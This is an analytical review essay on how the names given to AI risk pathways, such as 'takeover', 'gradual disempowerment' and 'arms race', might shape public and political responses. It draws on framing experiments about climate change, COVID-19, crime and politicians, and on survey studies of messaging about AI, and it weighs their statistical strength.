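A metaphor that runs through a whole text conveys more to readers than a name does. In *Metaphors for the War (or Race) Against Climate Change* (2017), Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau gave people one of three versions of a short article about American efforts to cut carbon emissions, which described those efforts as a war, a race, or simply the "issue" of climate change. People who read the war version saw climate change as more urgent and risky than those who read the race version, and were more willing to save energy. Readers of the plain version tended to fall in between, so replacing plain wording with a war metaphor should have a smaller effect than replacing a race metaphor with a war metaphor.

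Alarm also does not always go with willingness to act. In *The climate battle in America*, Gaele, Okonski and Martinez-Cruz report that war metaphors alarmed Republicans, while Democrats were more likely to act.

In *Thinking about the future* (2017), Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau, who also ran the war and race study, tested something closer to the difference between a sudden and a gradual AI pathway. They recruited 2,362 Americans to read an article about either a disaster that was approaching them or one that they were approaching. Some versions used words like "rapidly" and "quickly", and others used "gradually" and "slowly". The article also mentioned a national target for cutting emissions, dated 2025, 2040 or 2115.

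The researchers combined the answers into one score for how serious climate change seemed and another for how tractable it seemed. The tractability score covered whether the United States would meet its target, whether humans would solve the problem and whether disaster was inevitable. Climate change seemed more serious when it was described as approaching people than when people were described as approaching it, but the difference was tiny, about 7 percent of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much answers vary). On a question that divided people evenly, a difference that size would mean roughly 3 people in 100 changing their answer. Most of the effect came from people who doubted that humans were warming the planet.

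The paper's summary adds that an approaching disaster also seemed more tractable, at least when it was approaching fast. The evidence for this is weak. Among people who read the fast version, the difference was barely significant (p = 0.039), and the direct test of whether the wording's effect depended on speed was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.077).

The most useful result for AI labels, which the researchers barely discuss, is that whether the text said "rapidly" or "gradually" had no effect on how tractable climate change seemed. The fast wording did make the problem seem slightly more urgent, but the difference was barely significant. If AI is similar, the word "gradual" in "gradual disempowerment" would make the problem seem slightly less urgent but no easier or harder to solve.

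Target dates had more influence than adjectives. People thought the problem was easier to solve when the target was further away, and the effect came mainly from those who doubted climate science. This response is sensible, because a country is more likely to achieve a 30 percent cut in a century than in a decade.

### A cliff edge or a minefield

Johnstone and Stickles (2024), in *Navigating the climate change minefield*, compared a sudden event with a continuing process and measured perceived feasibility directly. They were worried about "doomism", the belief that catastrophic warming is now inevitable, which they say has overtaken disbelief as the main reason Americans give for opposing climate action.

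Johnstone and Stickles chose two metaphors already common in the news. The cliff edge suggests that people are safe until they fall, while the minefield suggests that the danger grows with every step. They expected the cliff edge to encourage more doomism because it divides the future into safety and disaster, with nothing in between.

Each participant read one paragraph written like a newspaper article, with the metaphor in the heading, the first sentence and the last. Half of these texts described people acting ("we are driving the earth towards it", "We must act fast"), and half left people out. A control group read a text that called climate change an "issue" and mentioned people in only some sentences. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 6, how urgent it was to save energy, how likely the United States was to avoid the worst-case scenario, and how much their own actions could help. The worst-case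 question measured feasibility, and answers from 1 to 3 counted as low.

The analysis included 1,201 of the 1,542 people recruited. Nearly all the others had failed a simple question about the paragraph they had just read. The study was open only to Americans who believed in climate change.

| Text | Predicted probability of a low feasibility answer |
|---|---|
| Control ("issue") | 0.66 |
| Cliff edge | 0.59 |
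| Minefield | 0.58 |
| Either metaphor, with people acting | 0.56 |

Both metaphors made people less pessimistic than the plain text did, though only the minefield's effect was clearly significant. For the cliff edge, the paper reports a test statistic of −1.08, which does not match its other figures. A coefficient of −0.30 with a standard error of 0.165 gives about −1.8, just short of the usual threshold of −1.96. Johnstone and Stickles call the result "marginally significant", which fits −1.8 much better than −1.08.

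With the corrected figure, the two metaphors look even more alike, and a direct comparison found no significant difference between them. If the groups were about equal in size, each metaphor had about 480 readers, so the experiment could have missed a true difference of up to about 7 points. Still, it did not support the prediction that a sudden event would seem more hopeless than a gradual process, which agrees with the results for "rapidly" and "gradually". The assumption that "takeover" must cause more despair than "gradual disempowerment" because it sounds more sudden therefore rests on an intuition that the closest test did not support.

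Johnstone and Stickles also found that each metaphor significantly reduced pessimism only when the text showed people acting. They suggest that a metaphor can counter doomism only if the text also shows someone who can act.

That is plausible and would be useful advice for people who write about AI, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. The paper compares each kind of text with the control and does not report how texts with people compare with texts without. That difference can be roughly estimated from the published figures. The two metaphors averaged about 0.585 and the texts with people came to 0.56, so the texts without people must have come to about 0.61. A gap of 5 points between groups of this size could easily be due to chance. In *Thinking about the future*, the fast version in which "we" were moving towards disaster also made the problem seem *less* tractable than the version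 in which disaster was moving towards us, so showing people in motion may not help if they are moving towards disaster.

No version of the paragraph changed how urgent the problem seemed, but 96 percent of participants already found it urgent, so there was little room for change. The versions also didn't change people's belief in their own power to help. Johnstone and Stickles point out that the texts described collective action while the question was about individual action, and a reader can reasonably think that a country will succeed and that one person's electricity use won't matter. The same mismatch could spoil a study of AI labels if researchers asked officials what they could personally do about a problem that requires several governments to act.

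Across all the versions, people who found climate change urgent were more likely to think that the country would fail to avoid the worst. This is only a correlation, but it matters for campaigners who judge a label by how much alarm it causes, because the people a label alarms may be the ones who think nothing will work.

### The war on COVID-19

Political leaders in China, France, Britain, the United States and Italy all described the COVID-19 pandemic as a war. Commentators feared that the metaphor would make people accept authoritarian government. They were predicting that a word would make people choose one kind of policy over its opposite, whereas the climate experiments mostly measured how much people wanted to do.

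Panzeri, Di Paola and Domaneschi (2021), in *Does the COVID-19 war metaphor influence reasoning?*, tested the prediction in Italy in June 2020, just after almost two months of strict lockdown. Participants read six short texts on subjects such as contact-tracing apps, vaccine distribution and false news. One group read neutral versions, and the other read versions with four to six war expressions in each. After each text, participants chose three of six policy statements, which came in opposed pairs, such as suspending civil liberties for a time or always protecting them. Their score was the number of war-like choices they made, up to a maximum of 18.

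Among the 202 people in the analysis, the average score was 3.37 for those who read about a war and 3.04 for those who did not, a difference that chance could easily produce. Although the study was small, the true difference is unlikely to be more than about one choice in eighteen, given how much the scores varied. Both groups overwhelmingly rejected the war-like options, even though the war group had read at least 24 military expressions.

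Panzeri and colleagues then looked for people who had responded to the metaphor. In the war group, participants further to the right chose more war-like options, as did those who got more of their news from social media and independent channels. In the neutral group, neither politics nor news sources made a significant difference. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory, and their sample leaned left, so the finding about politics depends on relatively few right-wing participants. That finding also differs from the crime research, in which Republicans responded to the metaphor less than others did.

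*It's a war! It's a battle! It's a fight!* reports three later experiments with 1,114 people in Germany and the United States, which also found only limited evidence that military metaphors changed how threatened people felt or whether they supported restrictions. The experiments compared military words with equally negative but less military ones, such as "struggle". This is a better control than neutral text because it separates the effect of the idea of war from the effect of negative wording.

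American research described by LSE (2022) likewise found that the phrase "war on covid" did little to change attitudes to restrictions. It also made people more likely to think that essential workers were motivated by pay and less likely to think they were motivated by service. Politicians who called nurses soldiers presumably did not intend this effect.

Research has found more harm from war metaphors for cancer than for COVID-19. Panzeri and colleagues review experiments by David Hauser and Norbert Schwarz in which describing cancer as an enemy made treatment seem harder, encouraged fatalism and reduced some people's intentions to take preventive measures. In their research review *War metaphors in public discourse* (2018), Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau conclude that such metaphors can help or harm depending on the context, and that blanket advice for or against them is misguided. Like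 a war metaphor, "takeover" implies an opponent who might win. Only a test with AI could show whether it discourages people, as "enemy" did with cancer, or has no effect, as with "war" and COVID-19.

### Familiar issues and new ones

Perhaps wording has so little effect on opinions about climate change and the pandemic because, as with crime, people have already made up their minds. Climate change has been in the news for decades, and by June 2020 adults in Italy had lived through lockdown and formed opinions about it.

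The history of the term "global warming" gives some support to this idea. More than a decade ago, Jonathon Schuldt, Sara Konrath and Norbert Schwarz asked 2,267 American adults whether the problem was real, calling it either "global warming" or "climate change", as ScienceBlog's *It's all in a name* reports. Among Republicans, 44 percent accepted that "global warming" was happening, compared with 60 percent for "climate change", according to the research group Sightline. About 86 percent of Democrats accepted either one. The Center for Climate Change Communication's *Global Warming vs. Climate Change* (2014) describes another national experiment, from January 2014, in which "global warming" was associated with stronger emotions and more support for action. At least among independents, it was also associated with greater certainty that the problem was real, so neither name was reliably more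 convincing.

Those differences have since shrunk. The Psychologist's *Researchers once found that people believe in "climate change"* (2020) reports that the choice between the two terms no longer seems to matter, and The Conversation's *If You Want Americans to Pay Attention to Climate Change* (2024) says the old partisan differences over them have faded. One likely reason is that people learned both names refer to the same problem. Two names for a single AI pathway, such as "gradual disempowerment" and "gradual loss of control", might also come to have similar effects, but "takeover" and "gradual disempowerment" should not, because they name different pathways.

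There are two explanations for why only some people respond to a metaphor, and they lead to different expectations about AI. Steen and colleagues, writing about crime, suggested that people rely on a metaphor only when they need it to understand the subject. If so, "takeover" would most influence officials who are new to AI, and its influence would fade as they learned more. Panzeri and colleagues prefer the explanation that people accept what a metaphor implies when it fits what they already believe. Their Italian results fit this explanation, though they come from one small exploratory analysis. If they are right, "takeover" would persuade an official who already favours tough security measures but not one who distrusts the security services, and learning about AI would not necessarily change that.

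Length alone does not seem to make wording effective. The Italian texts repeated the war metaphor dozens of times without a detectable effect, and the cliff edge and the minefield, each repeated three times, did not clearly reduce pessimism in the versions without people. Longer texts probably matter more when they add information, such as a date, a plan or someone carrying it out. Danielle Goldwert similarly suggested to Grist that compelling stories and concrete information about solutions might do more than terminology. A test of 17 longer climate exercises on 31,324 Americans also suggests that content matters, since positive messages did the most to encourage collective action, according to The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026).

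The climate results suggest that the choice of name for an AI risk matters most when the name appears without an explanation. On a meeting agenda or in a headline, an unfamiliar phrase like "gradual disempowerment" may get less attention than the problem deserves, as "climate justice" did. A one-sentence definition would probably recover much of that attention. If a briefing aims to persuade officials that the problem can be solved, explaining who could act and what they could do would probably help more than changing the name.

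## Whether politicians and officials react as the public does

Nearly everyone in the crime, climate and pandemic experiments was a student or an ordinary member of the public. Ministers, legislators and civil servants make policy for a living, have staff to read for them, and answer to parties and voters. Any of these differences might make a single word matter more or less to them. Political scientists have run many experiments on politicians, including a large one about AI, but none seems to compare names for AI risk pathways.

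### The same experiment on both groups

Joshua Kertzer's *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022) brought together 26 studies that had each run the same experiment on ordinary people and on political elites, such as current or former politicians, civil servants and military officers. The studies contained 162 treatment effects, which are the differences that an experimenter's change makes to people's answers. Framing effects are one kind. Kertzer checked how often these effects differed between elites and the public.

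Elites and the public differed significantly in 39 of 162 comparisons, or 24 percent. Chance alone would produce about eight significant results in that many comparisons, and after a correction for this, only 19 remained, or 12 percent. Kertzer concluded that the two groups usually respond in much the same way.

Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, got the same figures as Kertzer but questioned what they mean, because two groups that both ignore a treatment will seem to respond alike. Guntermann and Lenz removed 23 effects that did not test a political response, such as placebos, and merged similar effects from the same study, which left 90. The share that differed between elites and the public rose to 23 percent after the correction. Only 28 effects were significant among the public and 30 among elites,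 so most of the treatments may not have influenced anyone.

The effects on elites and the public differed in 7 percent of cases where neither group had reacted significantly, 43 percent where the public had, and 63 percent where elites had. The last two figures probably exaggerate the gap. Elite samples are usually small, so only large effects on elites count as significant, and chance often inflates them. Selecting those cases therefore also selects the ones in which elites look least like the public. Guntermann and Lenz say the numbers are too small for strong conclusions. Their averages also ignore the direction of each gap, so they don't show whether elites react more or less than the public.

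Whether politicians and the public react alike seems to depend on the kind of experiment. Guntermann and Lenz separated out the effects that involved well-established psychological biases, and their counts imply that 5 of these 24 differed between the groups before the correction, compared with 27 of the other 66. One of the widest gaps came from a study of political violence, in which the groups disagreed about how politics works. The public expected voters to reject candidates who supported violence, while politicians thought that supporting violence might, if anything, help them. The effect of changing one noun is more like a psychological bias, so it is more likely to be similar in both groups.

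Curtis Bram also found little difference between elites and the public. In five experiments, local politicians, state legislators and ordinary citizens were similarly willing to entrench their own party's power.

### Four tests of sitting politicians

In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) gave sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel four kinds of problem on which most people are known to be inconsistent. They concluded that politicians are at least as prone to these inconsistencies as citizens, though some of the four results support this better than others.

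The first problem was Kahneman and Tversky's choice between two disease programmes, worded in terms of either lives saved or deaths. The study's *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* give the figures for 154 politicians and 1,557 citizens. When the wording stressed lives saved, 41 percent of politicians chose the risky programme, compared with 80 percent when it stressed deaths. Among citizens, the share rose from 36 to 71 percent. The wording therefore shifted politicians' choices by 39 points and citizens' by 35, a four-point difference that chance could easily produce.

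However, this is one of the largest known framing effects. With 154 politicians, the margin of error on the gap between two wordings is about plus or minus 15 points. A study of that size can confirm a 39-point shift, but it would probably miss the shift of about 5 points that a single crime metaphor seems to cause among people choosing from a list.

The second problem concerned sunk costs, which are unrecoverable losses that should not affect decisions about the future. In it, a government had put 500 million dollars into loans for small businesses and got back less than it expected. The department in charge wanted another 100 million, and its officials predicted that this would earn back both the shortfall and the extra money. Among politicians, 84 percent voted to continue, compared with 71 percent of citizens.

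Sheffer and colleagues interpret this as a stronger tendency among politicians to keep funding a project because of money already lost on it. But if past losses had driven the decision, a larger loss should have made people keener to continue, and it did not. Politicians supported the extension slightly less when the shortfall was 200 million dollars (81 percent) than when it was 50 million (86 percent), though this could be chance. Voting yes was also sensible given the officials' prediction. Perhaps politicians trust a department's forecast more than citizens do. That would matter for AI labels, because the department that handles an issue also writes the forecast.

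The third result is closer to labelling. Politicians were more attached than citizens to a policy when the question presented it as the status quo. That label does give some information, since changing a policy has costs. Still, a proposal on AI may do better with politicians if its proponents describe it as an extension of an existing law, whatever name they give the risk.

The last problem tested patience by asking participants to choose between a benefit now and a larger one in two years. The researchers worked out how large the later benefit had to be before people would wait. Politicians and citizens were nearly the same, averaging 14.3 and 14.6 on the study's scale, though Canadian politicians were somewhat more patient than Canadian citizens. Mentioning an election made no clear difference to the politicians' choices. These results don't support the worry that politicians will ignore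 a slow pathway because they think only of the next election, but two years is very short compared with the decades that gradual disempowerment might take.

### What politicians choose to read

Politicians receive far more information than they can use, so a label could influence them simply by getting them to open a document. Researchers showed party leaders, ministers and ordinary members of parliament in the same three countries short summaries on various issues, and asked how likely they were to read the full text. The politicians were more interested in conflicts between political actors than in other conflicts. They also paid more attention when the summary held a political actor responsible for the problem than when it blamed someone else. Only members of opposition parties paid more attention to conflict than to consensus.

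This suggests that politicians will be more interested in an AI risk that people can blame on a government than in one that people can blame only on a machine. "AI takeover" sounds like a conflict, but not a political one. Under almost any title, a summary saying that the government has failed to stop companies from replacing officials with AI might get more readers. The experiment measured only what politicians said they would read, and nobody has repeated it with AI pathways.

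In another experiment, 410 politicians from these countries paid more attention to the same information when it came through the news media than when it came in a personal email.

### Whether expertise protects people

Many decisions about AI will begin with civil servants and advisers, whom governments hire for their education and experience. Kuehnhanss, Heyndels and Hilken (2015), in *Choice in politics*, asked whether those qualifications protect people from framing. They gave 127 students and professionals, about 6 percent of them public officials, three economic decisions modelled on the disease problem: a bailout for a European Union member state, a trade agreement, and the opening of an industry to competition at the cost of jobs. In each, participants chose between a guaranteed result and a gamble, with the outcomes described as either gains or losses.

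Across the whole sample, 70 to 78 percent chose the certain result when the wording stressed gains, and 35 to 52 percent did when it stressed losses. The researchers then separated the 59 people who had at least five years of university study and some work experience from the other 68.

| Decision | Highly qualified: share choosing certainty, gains then losses | Everyone else: share choosing certainty, gains then losses |
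|---|---|---|
| Bailout | 77% → 25% | 73% → 45% |
| Trade agreement | 77% → 41% | 63% → 59% |
| Jobs | 70% → 59% | 85% → 46% |

The better-qualified group reacted more to the wording in the first two decisions and less in the third. With so few people in each cell, these differences may be due to chance, and the researchers sensibly conclude only that expertise may not help. They also defined experts very broadly. Five years of university and a job do not make someone an expert on bailouts, so the study is weak evidence about how a specialist who has worked on one problem for years would react.

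Another of its results suggests the opposite. In a well-known 1988 experiment, 64 percent of people preferred the policy with lower unemployment when the question gave unemployment rates, but only 46 percent did when it gave the matching employment rates. Kuehnhanss and colleagues repeated the experiment and got 53 and 44 percent, neither clearly different from an even split. Officials see wording like "ten percent unemployed" and "90 percent employed" daily. The effect may be weaker than people thought, or the sample may have been too small to detect it.

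### An email about AI to 7,300 offices

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, ran the largest experiment on how politicians respond to messages about AI. In late 2021 they worked with an AI think tank to email the offices of all of the more than 7,300 American state legislators. It was a field experiment, so the legislators were doing their ordinary work and had not agreed to answer a survey.

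Each office received one of six versions of the email, chosen at random. The versions combined three kinds of content with two frames. The content was a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or, for a control group, background on the think tank and a link to its website. One frame stressed economic and technological competition, and the other stressed ethical and social implications. Schiff and Schiff give two examples of the stories, one about growing competition between the United States and China, and one about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

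The researchers measured engagement by recording who clicked through to further material and who registered for or attended a webinar on AI for state legislators. Expert information raised engagement by 28 percent compared with the control emails, and stories raised it by 34 percent. The researchers treat the two as equally effective. Many people had expected technical information to work better on a technical subject.

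Those are relative increases, and the absolute ones are much smaller. Researchers sent similar emails to candidates in Denmark's 2021 local elections, and about 25 percent clicked. The researchers describe the American click rate as comparable. If about 25 percent of the American offices engaged overall, and the three kinds of content went to equal numbers of offices, then engagement was about 21 percent in the control group, 27 percent with expert information and 28 percent with a story. On this rough estimate, including expert information or a story led 6 or 7 more offices in every 100 to engage.

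The two frames did equally well, and legislators of both parties responded to the ethical one. With more than 3,600 offices in each half, the experiment would probably have detected a true difference of about 3 points. The result is fairly strong evidence that American legislators in 2021 were as willing to hear about AI's social harms as about its economic importance. It is weaker evidence about labels, because the frames also differed in content and both used the word "AI".

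Schiff and Schiff also describe the stories as "persuasive", which goes beyond what they measured. A click shows that someone in the office, possibly an aide, was curious, and that person may have disagreed with the page it led to. The experiment did not measure which policy legislators preferred or whether they thought any policy could work. One legislator who clicked on the story about Williams could have wanted to ban facial recognition, and another to improve it.

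The history of American AI policy shows why researchers should measure policymakers' interest in an issue separately from the remedies they favour. According to *Looking through a policy window*, advocates of AI ethics were remarkably successful at getting social and ethical issues into federal policy debate, but the government largely added those concerns to a traditional strategy of promoting innovation and national strength.

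Politicians also talk about AI differently from the public. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) compared nearly 4.9 million tweets about AI by members of the public with 1,477 by members of Congress, all from 2017 to 2019. Ethics came up in about 28 percent of the tweets from Congress and 5 percent of the public's, innovation in 28 and 19 percent, and competition between countries in 13 and 4 percent.

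Schiff then checked whether public attention rose before congressional attention. It did for AI in general and for innovation, but not for ethics. Congress talked about ethics a good deal, but apparently did not take the subject from the public. Schiff warns that this pattern in timing does not prove influence, and it predates the public arguments over chatbots and AI catastrophe. If the pattern still holds, a campaign that gets the public to say "gradual disempowerment" may not get Congress to say it, unless people are using the phrase to talk about the economy.

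### Why a label might matter less to officials

Staff could reduce a label's effect on a politician by reading past a document's title and explaining what it means. In the email experiment, legislatures with more staff and resources engaged more. If that means their members see more explanations and fewer bare names, labels should affect them less, since the differences between climate terms mostly disappeared when everyone read a definition. But the label may also influence the aide who decides whether the politician sees the document, and nothing in the study of expertise suggests that a well-educated aide would be immune.

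Briefings have better evidence behind them. The political scientist Adam Zelizer prepared briefings on 16 real bills for a caucus in a southern state legislature, randomly assigned which information legislators received, and met about 75 of them. The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, summarises the research as showing that lawmakers take cues from their best-informed colleagues and follow when those colleagues change their minds. Thoroughly briefing one respected legislator might therefore have more effect than introducing a new name to everybody. But if that legislator drew a false inference from the briefing, it could spread to people who never read it.

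Party loyalty limits the effect of framing when a party has already taken a position, but the parties often had not taken one on AI. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and examined debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found broad support from both parties, even for regulation, partly because neither party had yet established a line on AI.

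The survey probably overstates the agreement. Only about 2 percent of the legislators contacted took part, and those interested in AI were presumably more likely to reply. The case studies covered only bills that became law, so they left out any that party conflict had blocked. Even so, few legislators at that time could have held views on AI so tied to party that a label could not influence them. Jacobson and colleagues think party divisions have since hardened, as AI became attached to subjects on which the parties already disagreed. If so, a label may now have less effect on what legislators think of the risk and more on whether they see it as the other party's cause.

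Legal definitions should reduce the influence of labels once someone starts drafting a law. Much of the early state legislation dealt with particular uses of AI, such as insurance pricing and automated vehicles. A bill of that kind has to say which systems it covers and what their owners must do, and it would work the same way whether its sponsor feared a takeover or a slow loss of influence. Labels could still affect the choice of a bill's subject, which is made before drafting. Nobody seems to have measured how much of a label's effect remains after drafting.

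### Why it might matter more

Lack of time is the simplest reason. If the estimate for the American emails is right, about three quarters of the offices never went beyond the message itself. The same was true of the Danish candidates, although they had been offered a report on their own region. Many politicians will therefore encounter an AI risk as a subject line or an agenda item, without the definition that might correct a false inference. The experiments show that politicians often read no further, but they do not show that such brief exposure changes anyone's preferences.

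AI is also newer to politicians than crime or climate change. Legislators in states that had not yet passed a law on AI were more likely to engage with the emails, whether the emails offered stories or expert information. These legislators may be easier to influence, because framing tends to affect people more when they have no settled opinion. But they were also looking for information, and someone who reads the fact sheet depends less on the title. The email experiment did not record opinions, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

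A label can also affect who handles the problem, which an experiment on individual preferences would miss. Jacobson and colleagues describe "subsystem shopping". A *policy subsystem* is the group of people and institutions that usually deal with a subject, such as criminal justice or education, together with the remedies they usually prefer. AI had no subsystem of its own, so people who wanted a law could choose which subsystem to place it in, and they often succeeded by avoiding the subjects that most divided the parties. For example, someone could present a bill on AI in insurance as a question of pricing or racial discrimination, and the second would be much more likely to split legislators by party.

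The names for AI pathways offer the same kind of choice between committees. "Takeover" suggests a security committee. "Gradual disempowerment" could go to committees on labour or taxation, where American parties have argued for generations, or to one overseeing government agencies' use of technology, where they have argued less. The case studies show people making such choices on purpose, but cannot show how often the wording alone determines which committee gets an issue, since sponsors also choose a committee for its members and powers.

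Even a small effect on individuals could become a large one here. Suppose a label changes the first choice of only one official in twenty, but that official is the one who forwards the document to the security committee. The committee asks security experts to testify, and they propose security tests. Its members may never have preferred those tests to a tax on AI profits, because none of them had the power to propose a tax.

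## What experiments on AI wording have found

Researchers have also tested how people respond to different ways of talking about AI. Apart from the emails to American legislators, nearly all of these experiments studied members of the public. They range from academic surveys with more than 10,000 participants to focus groups that help campaigners choose what to say. Several show how much wording matters when the subject is AI, which people know less well than crime or climate change.

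### Describing AI as if it had a mind

The phrase "AI takeover" describes AI as the one acting, which might lead people to imagine a machine with intentions. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI in humanlike terms changes people's opinions of it. They recruited Americans online between January and May 2026 and analysed answers from the 815 who passed a reading test.

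Each of the four main groups read seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles about either large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) or recommendation systems (which suggest films and products). The researchers edited each set of excerpts into two versions with the same content but different wording. For example, one group read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while another read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

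Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who was to blame for harms involving AI, whether humans might lose control of it, whether it would replace workers, whether safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. Hou and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. With the two technologies combined, the Bayes factors favoured no effect of humanlike language on 12 of the 13 measures and were inconclusive on the other.

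The finding on loss of control is less certain than that total suggests. The evidence favoured no effect for recommendation systems but was inconclusive for language models, which are much closer to the systems people fear might take over. The articles were also neutral explainers, and a verb that implies intention may matter more in a story about a machine seizing power than in one about how Netflix suggests films.

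A fifth group of 97 people read unedited excerpts about catastrophic risks, which the researchers call the "Doomsday" packet. Afterwards they thought AI was worse for society (a Bayes factor of about 147,000, overwhelming evidence) and had less confidence in safety testing (about 37, strong evidence). The results for their answers about loss of control were inconclusive, although one might expect the excerpts to change those answers most.

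Confidence in testing is close to perceived feasibility, so this is a rare sign that reading about catastrophe could make a remedy seem less likely to work. But everyone answered one set of questions about testing before the reading and a different set after it. If the second set led to more sceptical answers, confidence would seem to fall whatever people had read. The comparison between the four main groups avoids this problem because they all answered the same questions.

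The Doomsday readers also described a chatbot in more human terms afterwards. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but its Bayes factor of 2.67 is lower than a Bayes factor of 2.89 that they call weak evidence.

### Whether catastrophe distracts from present harms

Some critics object to any label that suggests human extinction because they think it draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, headlines about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or headlines about AI's benefits.

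The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which still concerned them much more. *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, a summary from the researchers' own institution, the University of Zurich, gives biased decisions and job losses as examples of these harms.

This is good evidence about individuals, but most of the critics' argument is about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, notes that the experiments leave open what happens to agendas, funding and regulators' attention. A person can be "very concerned" about two problems at once, but a committee with time for one hearing has to choose between them. If a "takeover" label leads the committee to hold that hearing on security testing, biased hiring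 software may have to wait, even though every member still worries about it.

### Which messages people find compelling

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, in an online survey of 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

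Messages about jobs did best. Messages about children also did well, and those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Participants were more likely to reject messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), and those about existential risk did worst.

According to the abstract, existential risk was the worst theme "across all demographics", but the detailed results contradict this. It was the worst or second worst for most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Each theme had only three messages, so a single bad one can change the ranking. A message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality did so badly that it pulled down the average for the mental health theme. Without it, the average was zero, meaning people picked the theme's other messages as best about as often as worst.

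A ranking also cannot show whether any message works, because one theme will come first and another last even if all six, or none, would persuade people to sign a petition. The study had no control group that could settle this.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle with dangers outside their experience. The survey did not test these explanations. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also involve mass death, did better than messages about existential risk, so avoiding thoughts of death is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Familiarity may matter more, as it seemed to with "climate justice".

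In the researchers' focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action. They often thought it was up to them to retrain. Introducing gradual disempowerment by talking about employment may therefore get people's attention but suggest the wrong remedy, since retraining would do little if AI could also do the new job better and more cheaply.

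### What a politician's statement can change

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, which included direct questions about policy. The survey covered 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Most read a three-paragraph statement by a fictitious politician about the economic effects of AI and automation. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs and promised to protect workers. In a balanced version, the politician called the future uncertain and promised to do both.

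Of the 3,304 people in the control group, who read no statement, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 percent were willing to sign one of three petitions. The table shows how each statement changed the answers, in percentage points.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Gave job losses as an argument | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
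| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

Only the optimistic and balanced statements reduced mobilization potential, although the paper is subtitled *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*. The pessimistic statement, the closest to a warning about AI risk, increased demand for intervention and left willingness to sign about the same.

The effects on particular policies were less straightforward. Support for redistribution rose after all three statements, including the optimistic one, so pessimism about jobs cannot be the only reason. Perhaps just thinking about AI and the economy was enough. Wording mattered more for robot taxes, which readers of the pessimistic version favoured more than readers of the optimistic one did. The optimistic and balanced versions each raised support for innovation tax credits by 3 to 4 points.

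Demand for intervention differed by about 9 points between the optimistic and pessimistic statements. The researchers got that difference by using three paragraphs that told readers what policies to expect, then a quiz they had to pass before continuing. A two-word label on a meeting agenda should have a smaller effect, as the crime experiments also suggest.

The effect had also faded about two months later, when Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again and found no differences between the groups in their policy preferences. A sample that size could have missed a small remaining effect, and an American presidential election and the fall of the German government had happened between the surveys.

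Only about 3 percent of participants went on to sign a petition on Change.org. The researchers could not match those signatures to the statements people had read, so the petition results in the table show effects on stated willingness to sign.

### "Arms race"

"Arms race" is a name for how countries compete, and it can apply to any of the pathways. The name may change which remedies seem possible. A government that thinks it is racing China may think a safety rule could make it lose. According to Pew Research Center (2026), President Donald Trump has described the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". In Pew's June 2026 survey, 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats said it was important for the country to be the AI leader.

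*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that American politicians use the idea of a race to limit regulation. For example, when Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing in 2025, he said the way to beat China was to innovate faster, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Cruz might well have opposed those regulations without the race label, so the example doesn't show that the label changed anyone's mind.

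Researchers ran the main experiment on the subject in 2018 and published it in 2019. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes how researchers told every participant that an "AI arms race" was beginning between the United States and China. The control group read nothing else. The other participants read one of three short news articles:

- The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead, with a quotation from a national security official.
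- The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of everyone.

Participants then considered two statements, one supporting more investment in military AI even if it worsened the arms race, and the other supporting cooperation with China even if it meant the United States lost some of its advantages.

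Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 percent. That figure is hard to compare with the gaps in other experiments because participants rated how much they agreed instead of choosing between policies. The article quoting Hawking contained the same warning about war but had no such effect, so the warning was not enough by itself. Chance may also have played a part, since only one of the six comparisons (three articles, two statements) showed a clear effect.

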